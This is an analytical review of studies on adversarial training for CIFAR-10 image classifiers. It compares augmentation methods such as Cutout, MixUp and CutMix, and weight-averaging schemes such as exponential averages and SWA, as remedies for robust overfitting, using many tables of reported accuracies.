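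With crops and flips alone, the network ended training at 47.5% robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack with five restarts. Cutout raised this to 51.2%, while AutoAugment left it at 47.4%. The training curves show that the AutoAugment run overfitted as much as the run with crops and flips alone, and the Cutout run overfitted less. Early stopping did better than either augmentation, reaching 54.1%, but that run also used the TRADES paper's other training settings, so the comparison isn't exact.

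Even the gain from Cutout is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Carmon and colleagues report 50.8% for a network trained without extra augmentation, with what appear to be the same settings. Cutout improves on that figure by only 0.4 points.

They also tried both augmentations in stability training, which adds random noise to each image instead of an attack and penalises the network when its prediction changes. A network trained this way can have a proven guarantee against perturbations of limited ℓ2 norm. Neither augmentation made much difference to the guaranteed accuracy. But stability training hadn't overfitted even without them, so if augmentation works by reducing overfitting, there was none to reduce.

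### Cutout and MixUp at many strengths

Rice and colleagues searched for better settings instead of reusing existing ones. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with plain PGD training for 200 epochs. For Cutout, they varied the side of the patch from 2 to 20 pixels, covering 0.4% to 39% of the image. For MixUp, they varied α from 0.2 to 2.0, which raises the fainter image's average share of the blend from 10% to 31%.

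The best settings were a 14-pixel patch for Cutout and α = 1.4 for MixUp, which makes the fainter image 28% of the mixed image on average. The errors below are measured against ten-step PGD. The final figures for Cutout and MixUp are averages over the last five epochs, and the final figure for early stopping comes from the checkpoint chosen with held-out images.

| Method | Robust error, final | Robust error, lowest | Clean error, final | Clean error at the lowest robust error |
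|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| MixUp | 49.1% | 46.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% |

When trained to the end, both augmented networks were about two percentage points worse than the early-stopped one. Combining augmentation with early stopping didn't help much either. Cutout's best checkpoint only matched the best one from plain training, and MixUp's was 0.4 points better, which is 40 of the 10,000 test images.

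MixUp's small lead is doubtful because it rests on the lowest robust error from any epoch, and that error varied between epochs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over the last five. If the error varied at random around 49.1% with that spread for 50 epochs, its lowest value would typically be about 46.1%, close to the 46.3% that Rice and colleagues recorded. The gap between MixUp's lowest and final error could therefore be mostly chance. That would explain why MixUp has a larger gap than Cutout in the table, even though Rice and colleagues saw clear overfitting in every Cutout run and much less with MixUp, whose robust error tended to keep falling as training went on.

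### A smaller fall from the same peak

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison as a benchmark for adversarial weight perturbation. They kept the network and the settings that Rice and colleagues had found best, attacked with 20-step PGD, and trained every network five times. They also tested under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255. The table gives robust accuracy, so higher is better.

| Training | ℓ∞: best → last | Fall | ℓ2: best → last | Fall |
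|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 52.79% → 44.44% | 8.35 | 69.15% → 65.93% | 3.22 |
| With Cutout | 52.78% → 50.37% | 2.41 | 69.38% → 67.68% | 1.70 |
| With MixUp | 52.87% → 49.76% | 3.11 | 70.11% → 68.20% | 1.91 |

Under the ℓ∞ limit, augmentation clearly reduced robust overfitting but did not make the best checkpoint more robust. Cutout removed 71% of the fall in robustness from the best to the last checkpoint and MixUp removed 63%, which left the final networks more than five points more robust than the one trained with neither. The best checkpoints with Cutout, with MixUp and with neither were within 0.1 points of one another, which is less than the variation between runs.

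Cutout therefore improves the last network by almost six points when training runs to the end, but it doesn't help when training stops early, because stopping early already avoids the loss that Cutout would reduce. Early stopping is also simpler and needs no search for a patch length.

Adversarial weight perturbation reached 55.4% in the same comparison, so this network could exceed the common peak of about 52.8% with these images. Cutout and MixUp did not improve the best checkpoint.

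The exception was MixUp under the ℓ2 limit, where its best checkpoint scored almost a point higher than that of plain training, about four standard errors over five runs. Picking the best epoch of a noisy curve inflates MixUp's score here too, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gain. Wu and colleagues describe this ℓ2 limit as easier than the ℓ∞ one, so perhaps a ResNet-18 trained against the milder attack has capacity left for blended images.

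Cutout did slightly better than MixUp under ℓ∞, which is only weak evidence against the idea that one-hot labels cause robust overfitting. If they do, MixUp should have prevented more of the decline than Cutout, because it softens the labels. The evidence is weak because MixUp softens the labels of clear photographs as much as those of ambiguous ones.

### Learned policies and colour changes

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which ingredients of adversarial training matter. They did not retest Cutout or MixUp, citing the results of Rice and colleagues. They tested AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix, all with default settings. AugMix blends several altered copies of the same image. They also tested a colour augmentation from SimCLR, a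 method for learning from unlabelled images. This augmentation converts one image in five to greyscale and randomly shifts the colours by an adjustable amount, called the jitter strength.

Their baseline was a WRN-28-10 with plain PGD training. For each augmentation, they trained two networks with early stopping, kept the one that was more robust on held-out images, and measured its robustness with AA+MT. The results therefore compare best checkpoints and don't show whether augmentation reduced the decline in robustness later in training. The last column gives results for the same test with 500,000 extra training images.

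| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| AutoAugment | 86.24% | 50.37% | 56.57% |
| AugMix | 82.05% | 50.12% | 56.62% |
| RandAugment | 85.01% | 47.37% | 52.48% |
| Grey conversion, no jitter | 84.29% | 51.49% | 58.70% |
| Grey conversion, jitter 0.1 | 84.19% | 50.87% | 58.27% |
| Grey conversion, jitter 0.2 | 83.80% | 51.10% | 58.43% |
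| Grey conversion, jitter 0.3 | 82.87% | 50.89% | 57.98% |
| Grey conversion, jitter 0.4 | 83.42% | 50.01% | 57.04% |
| Grey conversion, jitter 0.5 | 83.43% | 49.51% | 57.20% |

The baseline figures are averages over ten runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.23 points without extra images and 0.25 with them. Compared with that variation, the losses from AutoAugment and AugMix are small, but RandAugment's loss of 3.4 points is large. RandAugment's success in ordinary training therefore did not predict its effect in adversarial training.

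Grey conversion without jitter gained 0.69 points, three times the standard deviation. With the extra images it gained 0.29 points, which could easily be chance. Adding jitter at the highest strength took away two points. So the same scheme can help slightly or do harm depending on one setting, but Gowal and colleagues varied such a setting only for colour. They note that the other three methods had mostly been tuned for ImageNet and would need more tuning to compete with simple crops. A small search over RandAugment's two settings might have shown whether the method was unsuitable or its default strength was too high.

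All three default methods did more harm when the training set was larger. The drop from AutoAugment grew from 0.4 points without the extra images to 1.8 with them, and the drop from RandAugment grew from 3.4 to 5.9. We would expect this if augmentation makes up for a shortage of images, because more real photographs reduce the shortage but the network still has to handle the distortions.

Some choices unrelated to augmentation mattered more. When Gowal and colleagues replaced the two sudden drops in the learning rate with a gradual cosine schedule, robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 47.49%, even with early stopping. Carmon and colleagues had used a cosine schedule in their trial, so late overfitting may not have been the only reason their baseline was weak.

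### Too weak or too strong

Cutout and MixUp are regularisers, meaning that they make it harder for a network to fit its training data too closely. Rice and colleagues thought that each setting they tried of either method was too weak to prevent robust overfitting or so strong that it held back learning.

Robust accuracy on the training images shows whether a regulariser is too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, the network still fits the training images very well late in training, while its accuracy on attacked test images falls. If it is too strong, robust accuracy stays low on both training and test images, with little gap between them. Augmentation can beat early stopping only if a range of strengths between these extremes lets the network learn well without losing robust test accuracy later in training.

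The Cutout trials suggest that the two problems can overlap, and that a patch can be too strong even while it is too weak to stop overfitting. Longer patches reduced the overfitting, but it still occurred with a 20-pixel patch, and the final error was worse than with 14 pixels.

Clean accuracy is the best evidence that MixUp was too strong. At the last checkpoint in Wu and colleagues' trials, clean accuracy was 84.6% with plain training and 78.5% with MixUp. Robust overfitting barely affects clean accuracy, so the six-point difference probably means the network had trouble learning from images that were both blended and attacked.

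The evidence against Cutout is weaker. Cutout lowered clean accuracy by only a percentage point at the last checkpoint, and the two papers disagree about its effect at the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83.6% with Cutout and 81.8% with plain training, while Wu and colleagues report 81.0% with Cutout and 85.6% with plain training.

This diagnosis explains little, though, because any regulariser with a disappointing best setting is too weak below that setting and too strong above it. We would like to know why there was no good range in between, and whether some other change to the training would create one.

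Network size is one possible explanation. A ResNet-18 may be too small to learn from mixed images and full-strength attacks together, as Huang and colleagues' ResNet-20 seemed to be. A larger network might fit the same images easily, in which case augmentation that is too strong for a ResNet-18 could be right for a WRN-28-10.

Too little training time may also have been a reason. A network presumably needs longer to learn from more varied images, but Rice and colleagues trained the augmented networks for the same 200 epochs as the plain ones. Gowal and colleagues tried 400 epochs, and robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 50.16%. But they used only crops and flips, so we can't tell from their result whether an augmented network would have benefited from the extra time.

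### What the trials left out

Side by side, the four trials have clear gaps.

| Trial | Network | Augmentations | Source of the settings | Checkpoint measured | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Cutout, AutoAugment | Original papers | Last | 40-step PGD |
| Rice and colleagues | PreAct ResNet-18 | Cutout, MixUp | Own search | Best and last | 10-step PGD |
| Wu and colleagues | PreAct ResNet-18 | Cutout, MixUp | Rice and colleagues | Best and last | 20-step PGD |
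| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | AutoAugment, RandAugment, AugMix, colour | Defaults, with a search for colour | Best | AA+MT |

None of the tables in these papers gives the best checkpoint of a large network trained with Cutout or MixUp. The evidence that these two methods don't raise the peak comes entirely from a ResNet-18, and mostly from one search for settings. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, which makes the figures more precise but doesn't show whether they hold for other networks or settings. None of the four teams tried CutMix, although its paper had appeared in 2019.

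Rice and colleagues also seem to have chosen the patch length and α by the error at the end of training. The setting that best limits a late decline does not necessarily give the highest peak accuracy. A milder augmentation might reduce overfitting less but still produce a slightly better network at epoch 103.

The choice of attack is a smaller concern. Three of the four trials relied on PGD alone, which can give a misleading measure of augmentation's effect, as the conflicting results of Huang and colleagues show. A stronger evaluation could have shifted the scores of Cutout and MixUp by a point or so in either direction, changing their ranking. It would probably not overturn the finding that they limit the late decline, because those differences are above five points.

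The evidence supports some published claims about augmentation better than others. Rice and colleagues wrote that no remedy "in isolation" improved significantly on early stopping, apart from the one that used extra images. Their data and the five repeated runs support this for Cutout and MixUp on a ResNet-18 under the ℓ∞ limit. Gowal and colleagues concluded that schemes which work well in ordinary training "do not necessarily improve robust generalization", and the RandAugment result alone establishes that. But they also described Cutout and MixUp as "not very effective" in adversarial training in general, citing only the ResNet-18 experiments. Carmon and colleagues made a broader claim on less evidence. They wrote that the gains from augmentation "do not manifest in robust training" after trying two augmentations at one setting each.

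The most important omission was weight averaging. Gowal and colleagues found in the same paper that it improved robustness, but they tested averaging and augmentation separately, each against the same 50.80% baseline, which had no averaging. They therefore had no result for the two combined.

This follows from their method of changing one ingredient at a time and then combining the ones that had helped. It is a sensible way to search, since ten ingredients already make 45 pairs and each network takes a lot of compute to train, but it discards any ingredient that helps only when combined with another. Their final recipe combined weight averaging with TRADES, a larger network and a different activation function, but with none of the stronger augmentations. Rebuffi and colleagues tried weight averaging with stronger augmentation the following year.

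## What does averaging a network's weights do?

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, a running average that researchers use only to test the network. Training does not change, because the optimiser still updates the latest weights, and the attacks and gradients still use them.

### The exponential average and its decay rate

Gowal and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues both used an exponential moving average, which they updated after every training step:

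$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

θ is the latest weights, θ′ is the averaged weights, and τ is the decay rate, a number just below 1. Suppose the average of one weight is 0.5 and its latest value is 0.6. With τ = 0.999, one update moves the average to 0.5001. If the weight stayed at 0.6, the average would reach about 0.563 after 1,000 steps, closing 63% of the gap.

The newest weights enter the average with a share of 1 − τ, and each later step multiplies that share by τ. Weights that are *k* steps old therefore have a share of

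$$(1-\tau)\,\tau^{k}$$

The last *n* steps make up 1 − τⁿ of the average. For *n* = 1/(1 − τ), that is about 63%, so 1/(1 − τ) is a convenient measure of how far back the average reaches. With batches of 512 images, one epoch of CIFAR-10 takes about 98 steps. A decay rate of 0.999, which Rebuffi and colleagues usually use, reaches back 1,000 steps, or about 10 epochs, while 0.9925 reaches back 133 steps, or 1.4 epochs.

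The same τ covers a different number of epochs when the batch size changes. With batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps, and τ = 0.999 covers only 2.6 epochs. Gowal and colleagues adjusted for this in their final recipe by defining τ as 0.995 per 1,024 images. For batches of 512 they used √0.995 ≈ 0.9975, because two such steps shrink the old weights' share as much as one step at 0.995. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) gives 0.995 as the common setting, which covers half an epoch with batches of 128 and two epochs with batches of 512.

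### The equal-weight average

The older idea of giving all the saved weights an equal share goes back to work on convex optimisation around 1990. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, adapted it to neural networks as stochastic weight averaging (SWA). Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, for the full number of epochs or about three quarters of it.
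2. Continue with a learning rate that is constant and fairly high, or that falls and jumps back up in cycles.
3. Save the weights after each epoch or at the end of each cycle, and update the average with θ′ ← (*n*θ′ + θ)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of networks already in it.
4. Recompute the network's batch-normalisation statistics for the averaged weights.

The last step is necessary because many networks rescale the signals in each layer using a mean and standard deviation recorded during training. These statistics correspond to the latest weights and may not fit the averaged ones, so Izmailov and colleagues run the training images through the averaged network once more and record new values. With an exponential average, one can instead average the recorded statistics along with the weights.

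The high learning rate in the second step keeps the weights changing. Izmailov and colleagues found that the weights then move around the edge of a region of good networks and never reach its centre, as *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) also describes. Averaging moves them towards the centre. If ten saved networks lay at the same distance from the centre in independent directions, their average would be about a third as far away (1/√10). Networks saved from one training run are not independent, so the true reduction is smaller.

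In ordinary training, SWA improved accuracy by over 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and over 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. The averaged network often had a slightly higher training loss than the network it came from, but it made fewer errors on test images. The method took almost no extra time, and storing the second copy increased memory use by around 10%.

Izmailov and colleagues wrote that the exponential average, combined with a falling learning rate, smooths the path of training but performs about as well as no averaging. The same combination later worked in adversarial training. One reason may be that robust accuracy varies more from one epoch to the next than ordinary accuracy does, which leaves more for an average to smooth out.

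Many later papers also call the exponential version "stochastic weight averaging", but over a long run it gives early weights much less influence than an equal-weight average does. After 100 epochs of 98 steps, the first epoch makes up 1% of an equal-weight average but less than 0.001% of an exponential average with τ = 0.999.

### Averaging alone in adversarial training

Three teams applied weight averaging to adversarial training in September and October 2020. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, wanted a less computationally demanding substitute for an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions for each image are combined. Adversarially training several networks takes a great deal of computation, and there is no good choice of which to attack, because a perturbation fitted to a single member is a poor attack on the group, and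 one fitted to the group is too weak to train the members well. Weight averaging requires training and attacking only one network.

Gowal and colleagues, the second team, measured the effect of averaging by itself. They added an exponential average of the weights to their baseline, a WRN-28-10 trained with PGD, crops and flips, and tried nine values of τ. The table shows the change in robust accuracy under AA+MT at the best checkpoint for four of these values. The run with 500,000 extra images had a quarter as many steps, each on a larger batch, so an average with the same τ covers four times as large a share of training.

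| τ | Reach in steps | Share of the run | Change | Share of the run with extra images | Change with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 40 | 0.05% | −0.15 | 0.2% | −0.04 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.3% | +1.30 | 1.0% | +0.73 |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 0.5% | +1.51 | 2.1% | −0.22 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.3% | +1.41 | 5.1% | −1.25 |

Gowal and colleagues found that, without extra images, weight averaging with τ = 0.999 raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points, about six times the baseline's standard deviation between runs. The two neighbouring settings of τ did about as well. Averaging hardly changed clean accuracy. In the same study, switching from plain PGD training to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 1.11 points but lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

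The gain of 0.73 points with extra images is less certain, because it is the best of nine results and the settings on either side of it gained 0.33 and lost 0.22. Averaging over too much of the run can clearly hurt, perhaps because it mixes in weights from before a drop in the learning rate. But Rebuffi and colleagues later found that averaging helped with the same number of extra images when the schedule had one drop instead of two. The best τ therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

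Averaging also made the choice of when to stop training less critical. An unaveraged network's robustness peaks briefly after the second drop in the learning rate, and evaluating it at the wrong time can miss the peak. The averaged network stayed near its best for about 25 epochs. It also reached about 50% robust accuracy against 40-step PGD early in training, long before the learning rate was lowered. Averaging thus seems to provide some of the benefit of a lower learning rate while the rate is still high.

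### Averaging combined with distillation

In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, the third team, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), combined SWA with distillation from two teachers that had the same architecture as the network in training. One teacher was trained adversarially and the other ordinarily. AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes the loss as a weighted sum of the usual adversarial loss and one distillation loss for each teacher. The teachers smooth the network's predictions and SWA smooths its weights. Averaging begins at the first drop in the learning rate, when robust overfitting normally begins.

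Chen and colleagues report that clean accuracy rose by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across five datasets and several forms of adversarial training. The larger gain in clean accuracy makes sense if the comparison is with early stopping, which ends training before clean accuracy has finished improving. A network that doesn't overfit can train to the end.

These results don't show how much averaging contributed. Dong, Liu and Shang provide a partial answer by rerunning the recipe on a PreAct ResNet-18 and testing it with AutoAttack. In their "tuned" version, an algorithm uses held-out images to choose how much to soften the robust teacher's predictions and how much weight to give them relative to the original label.

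| Training on CIFAR-10 | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.35% | 41.42% | 84.91% |
| Robust teacher | 48.76% | 46.33% | 85.49% |
| Both teachers and SWA | 49.98% | 49.89% | 85.52% |
| Both teachers and exponential average, τ = 0.999 | 49.01% | 48.01% | 86.20% |
| Tuned robust teacher | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.47% |
| Tuned robust teacher, ordinary teacher and SWA | 50.03% | 50.05% | 84.91% |

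The full recipe almost eliminates the late decline on CIFAR-10. The robust teacher alone removes more than half of it, and adding the ordinary teacher and SWA removes most of the rest. Tuning the robust teacher nearly stops the decline without averaging, but adding SWA and the ordinary teacher still raises the best checkpoint by a point. Averaging may therefore do more than limit overfitting, although the ordinary teacher could account for some of that gain.

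The third and fourth rows use the same two teachers and differ only in the kind of average. Replacing SWA with an exponential average lowered robust accuracy by one point at the best checkpoint and by almost two at the last. Starting the exponential average later in training made almost no difference, as expected from the formula, because the earliest weights soon drop out of such an average.

The recipe works less well on SVHN. Its best checkpoint reached 47.9% robust accuracy, about the same as the 47.8% from plain training, and accuracy still fell by 1.4 points by the end. With the tuned teacher, the best checkpoint reached 50.6% and the drop was only half a point. The quality of the soft labels evidently matters a lot, and averaging can't make up for poor ones.

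### Why the average still overfits

Rebuffi and colleagues found that an averaged network trained with only pad-and-crop still loses robust accuracy late in training. They explain that older weights count for less and less in the exponential average. Their recipe trains for 400 epochs and lowers the learning rate two thirds of the way through. With τ = 0.999, weights from before the drop make up 38% of the average 10 epochs after it, 5% after 30 epochs, and almost nothing at the end of training. By then, the average comes almost entirely from a network that has been overfitting for a long time.

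An equal-weight average has the same problem in a milder form. If averaging starts at epoch 100 and robust accuracy peaks at epoch 103, about 97% of the networks in the average by epoch 200 come from after the peak. Each early network still counts as much as each later one, but the degraded networks soon outnumber the good ones. This may be why Chen and colleagues also needed distillation, which limits overfitting in the weights being averaged.

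A theoretical result also suggests that averaging reduces overfitting without removing its cause. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) derives an upper limit on the gap between robust error on training images and on test images. SWA halves this limit and leaves the limit on training error unchanged. The factor of one half makes sense if the limit grows in proportion to the number of training steps, because the weights in an equal average over the whole run come, on average, from halfway through it. But the limit describes the worst case, so halving it need not halve the actual gap.

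Rebuffi and colleagues saw a delayed decline, which fits the small-loss explanation of robust overfitting but doesn't rule out a sharp loss landscape as the cause. Late in training, all the weights in the average may come from a sharp region, so their average may not be in a flat one.

Averaging still helped a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES and early stopping. Robust accuracy under AA+MT rose from 53.66% to 54.44% with pad-and-crop and from 42.27% to 49.74% without augmentation. We might have expected a smaller gain without augmentation, because a network that sees the same 50,000 pictures in every epoch should overfit especially badly. Perhaps such a network begins to overfit while the learning rate is still high. Its best single checkpoint would then be noisy, and averaging helps noisy checkpoints most. Even so, the averaged network without augmentation remained almost four points below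 the unaveraged one with pad-and-crop, so averaging is no substitute for augmentation.

### Using the average as a teacher

Some later methods use the averaged network during training as well as at test time. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), an exponential average of the network's own weights acts as the teacher. The training target for each attacked image mixes the teacher's softened predictions with the original label, and the teacher's share grows as training goes on. This removes the need to train separate teachers first, which is the main extra work in the recipe of Chen and colleagues. The average also influences what the network learns. If memorising one-hot labels causes robust overfitting, such a method can act on the cause, whereas plain averaging only combines weights that training has already produced.

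## How much does augmentation help once the weights are averaged?

Rebuffi and colleagues raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.4% to 57.5% by adding CutMix to a training setup that already averaged the weights. The other augmentations they tried also helped, though less. Their baseline also used early stopping, so augmentation improved on early stopping, which it had not done in the 2020 trials.

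### Training and evaluation

Most of their experiments used a WRN-28-10. They trained it with TRADES for 400 epochs, in batches of 512, and cut the learning rate tenfold two thirds of the way through. At every training step, a ten-step attack searched for the perturbation that most changed the network's prediction. The weight average had a decay rate of τ = 0.999. One run took about two and a half hours on 32 Google TPU cores.

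For each setting, they trained two networks and kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images under 40-step PGD. They then tested the better of the two checkpoints with AA+MT. This evaluation is demanding because its two AutoAttack components each take 100 steps from five starting points, and MultiTargeted takes 200 steps from ten.

### The gains on CIFAR-10

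All the networks in this table are WRN-28-10s with averaged weights.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 84.32% | 54.44% | – |
| MixUp | – | 55.4–55.6% | 0.9–1.2 |
| RandAugment | 86.65% | 55.46% | 1.02 |
| AutoAugment | 86.51% | 55.68% | 1.24 |
| RandAugment without three operations | 86.30% | 56.51% | 2.07 |
| CutMix | 86.09% | 57.50% | 3.06 |
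| CutMix and RandAugment without three operations | – | 58.09% | 3.65 |

MixUp's gain is given as a range because Rebuffi and colleagues report 0.91 points in the main text, but the accuracy in their appendix implies 1.18. They also tried Cutout, RICAP (which assembles an image from pieces of four others) and SmoothMix (a form of CutMix in which the patch has soft edges). All three improved robustness more than MixUp but less than CutMix. These three and CutMix also raised clean accuracy, by 1.5 points on average.

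The gain from CutMix is much larger than the variation between runs. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of this work, reports robust accuracies of 54.44 ± 0.39% for ten networks trained with pad-and-crop and 57.50 ± 0.24% for ten trained with CutMix. If these margins are standard deviations, the difference between one network of each kind would have a standard deviation of about 0.46 points, and the gain of 3.06 points is almost seven times as large. The gains from MixUp, RandAugment and AutoAugment are less certain because they are about a point each, only two to three times that standard deviation.

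The best evidence of how much averaging matters comes from comparing averaged and unaveraged weights within one recipe, with the same network, loss, batch size and schedule. Averaging added 0.78 points with pad-and-crop and about five with CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues report that two unaveraged CutMix networks, when combined, scored 56.35%, which was 3.82 points more than one alone, so a single one must have scored about 52.5%. CutMix was therefore about a point worse than pad-and-crop without averaging and three points better with it.

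The preprint gives similar comparisons from trials that varied the strength of each augmentation. Averaging added at most 5.79 points with MixUp, 3.14 with CutMix and 2.05 with Cutout. The CutMix gain is below five points, perhaps because these trials used a patch of fixed size, while the standard version draws the size at random. Averaging helped much more with any of the three than with pad-and-crop alone.

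The training curves also show the best checkpoints of a large network trained with Cutout or MixUp, which none of the 2020 trials had reported. Without averaging, Cutout and CutMix peaked at about the same robust accuracy as pad-and-crop, and MixUp peaked clearly lower. Rice and colleagues' finding that augmentation doesn't raise the peak thus holds for a WRN-28-10 as well as for a ResNet-18. After the learning rate dropped, the unaveraged networks trained with pad-and-crop or Cutout lost robust accuracy, while those trained with MixUp or CutMix did not. The averaged MixUp and CutMix networks kept improving to the end of training, apart from a brief dip at the learning-rate drop, when the average mixed very different weights.

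CutMix did better than Cutout, as we would expect if one-hot labels cause robust overfitting. But the result could also mean that images whose loss gets too small cause it. When a label is 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat, the cross-entropy loss can't fall below 0.56, however closely the network fits the image. CutMix also fills the removed patch with real image content, which could help for reasons unrelated to the label.

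### Checks for gradient masking

A defence can seem to work because it makes gradients useless to the attacker, a problem known as gradient masking. Rebuffi and colleagues checked for it by running the four parts of AutoAttack one after another. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each part, both for their network and for the previous record holder, from Gowal and colleagues.

| Network | Cross-entropy PGD | PGD on score differences | FAB | Square Attack |
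|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CutMix | 61.01% | 57.61% | 57.61% | 57.61% |
| WRN-70-16, CutMix | 62.65% | 60.07% | 60.07% | 60.07% |
| WRN-70-16, earlier record | 59.39% | 57.21% | 57.20% | 57.20% |

Square Attack uses no gradients. If the CutMix networks had only seemed robust because their gradients were hard to exploit, it should have broken some images that the other attacks couldn't, but it broke none. The size of the gain does depend on the attack. On the WRN-70-16, CutMix leads by 3.26 points under the cross-entropy attack alone and by 2.87 under all four, so a test with ordinary PGD would have slightly overstated its benefit.

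Two further checks used the larger CutMix network. As the attacker's limit grew from zero to 64/255, robust accuracy fell gradually, so PGD was still finding adversarial examples. When the number of attack steps varied from 5 to 1,000, accuracy stopped falling after about 50, so the 100 steps used in the evaluation were enough. Plots of the loss around two test images looked smooth, but two images are weak evidence, and Rebuffi and colleagues say such plots are hard to interpret.

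### Smaller and larger networks

CutMix raised robust accuracy on all six networks they tried. The weights are averaged in both columns.

| Network | Clean, pad-and-crop | Clean, CutMix | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% | 1.76 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% | 2.28 |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% | 3.06 |
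| WRN-34-10 | 84.89% | 86.18% | 55.13% | 58.09% | 2.96 |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% | 3.56 |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% | 2.90 |

The WRN-70-16's robust accuracy of 60.07% was then the highest on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without extra images, 2.93 points above the previous record, also from DeepMind. The WRN-28-10's result may be more impressive, because with CutMix it slightly surpassed the WRN-70-16 trained with pad-and-crop, despite having less than a seventh as many weights.

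On the two ordinary ResNets, CutMix increased robust accuracy but reduced clean accuracy, by 2.6 points on the ResNet-18 and 1.3 on the ResNet-34. On the wide networks it increased both. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, attribute this to capacity, meaning how much a network can learn. They treat augmentation as training on one kind of image (augmented) and testing on another (unaltered), and borrow an upper limit on the test error from the theory of such problems:

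$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{aug}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\text{aug},\text{test}) + \lambda$$

Here ε is an error rate, not the perturbation radius. The first term on the right is the error on augmented images, *d* measures how much augmented and unaugmented images differ, and λ is the lowest total error that a single network of this type could reach on both. Augmentation that increases variety can reduce overfitting, but it also increases *d*, and a small network may have a large λ because it cannot handle both kinds of image well. Adversarial training makes the task even harder. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it can't predict how much a particular network will gain.

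The capacity explanation fits the difference between the ResNets and the wide networks, but not the results among the wide networks, where the gain doesn't grow steadily with size. A comparison of published results by Addepalli and colleagues also suggests that a ResNet-18 may not gain at all. One method in the comparison, self-ensemble adversarial training, combines networks from successive stages of one run. Adding CutMix to this method lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.3% to 49.1% on a ResNet-18 and raised it from 55.7% to 56.0% on a WRN-34-10.

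### Other attacks and datasets

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the comparison of pad-and-crop with CutMix under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255 and on three other datasets. One of these, TinyImageNet, is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images.

| Test | Network | Clean: pad-and-crop → CutMix | Robust: pad-and-crop → CutMix | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 88.60% → 91.35% | 72.56% → 76.12% | 3.56 |
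| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 90.90% → 92.43% | 74.50% → 76.66% | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 59.05% → 62.97% | 28.75% → 30.50% | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 59.65% → 65.76% | 30.62% → 33.24% | 2.62 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 53.27% → 53.69% | 21.83% → 23.83% | 2.00 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 92.87% → 94.52% | 56.83% → 57.32% | 0.49 |

On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy improved more than robust accuracy, rising 6.1 points on the larger network. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so a network has more to gain from extra variety. The larger network reached 32.43% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.40 points above the previous best result without extra images.

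The exception is SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, where the gain of half a point in robust accuracy could be chance. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected little there, because many SVHN images contain several digits and the label refers only to the one in the centre. If CutMix pastes a patch over a neighbouring digit, the correct answer is still the central digit, but the label changes in proportion to the patch's area. If the patch covers most of the central digit but only a quarter of the image, that digit still has a probability of 0.75 in the label. On CIFAR-10, one object usually fills much of the picture, so area is a better guide to what the image shows.

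### What else had changed since 2020

The earlier trials differed in more than the lack of averaging. Rice and colleagues used a smaller network and plain PGD training for 200 epochs. The 2020 experiments of Gowal and colleagues are a closer comparison, because they used the same WRN-28-10 and much the same evaluation, but they also used plain PGD training, for 200 epochs with batches of 128. Their networks used the ReLU activation function, which sets negative signals to zero, and the 2021 networks used Swish, a smooth alternative.

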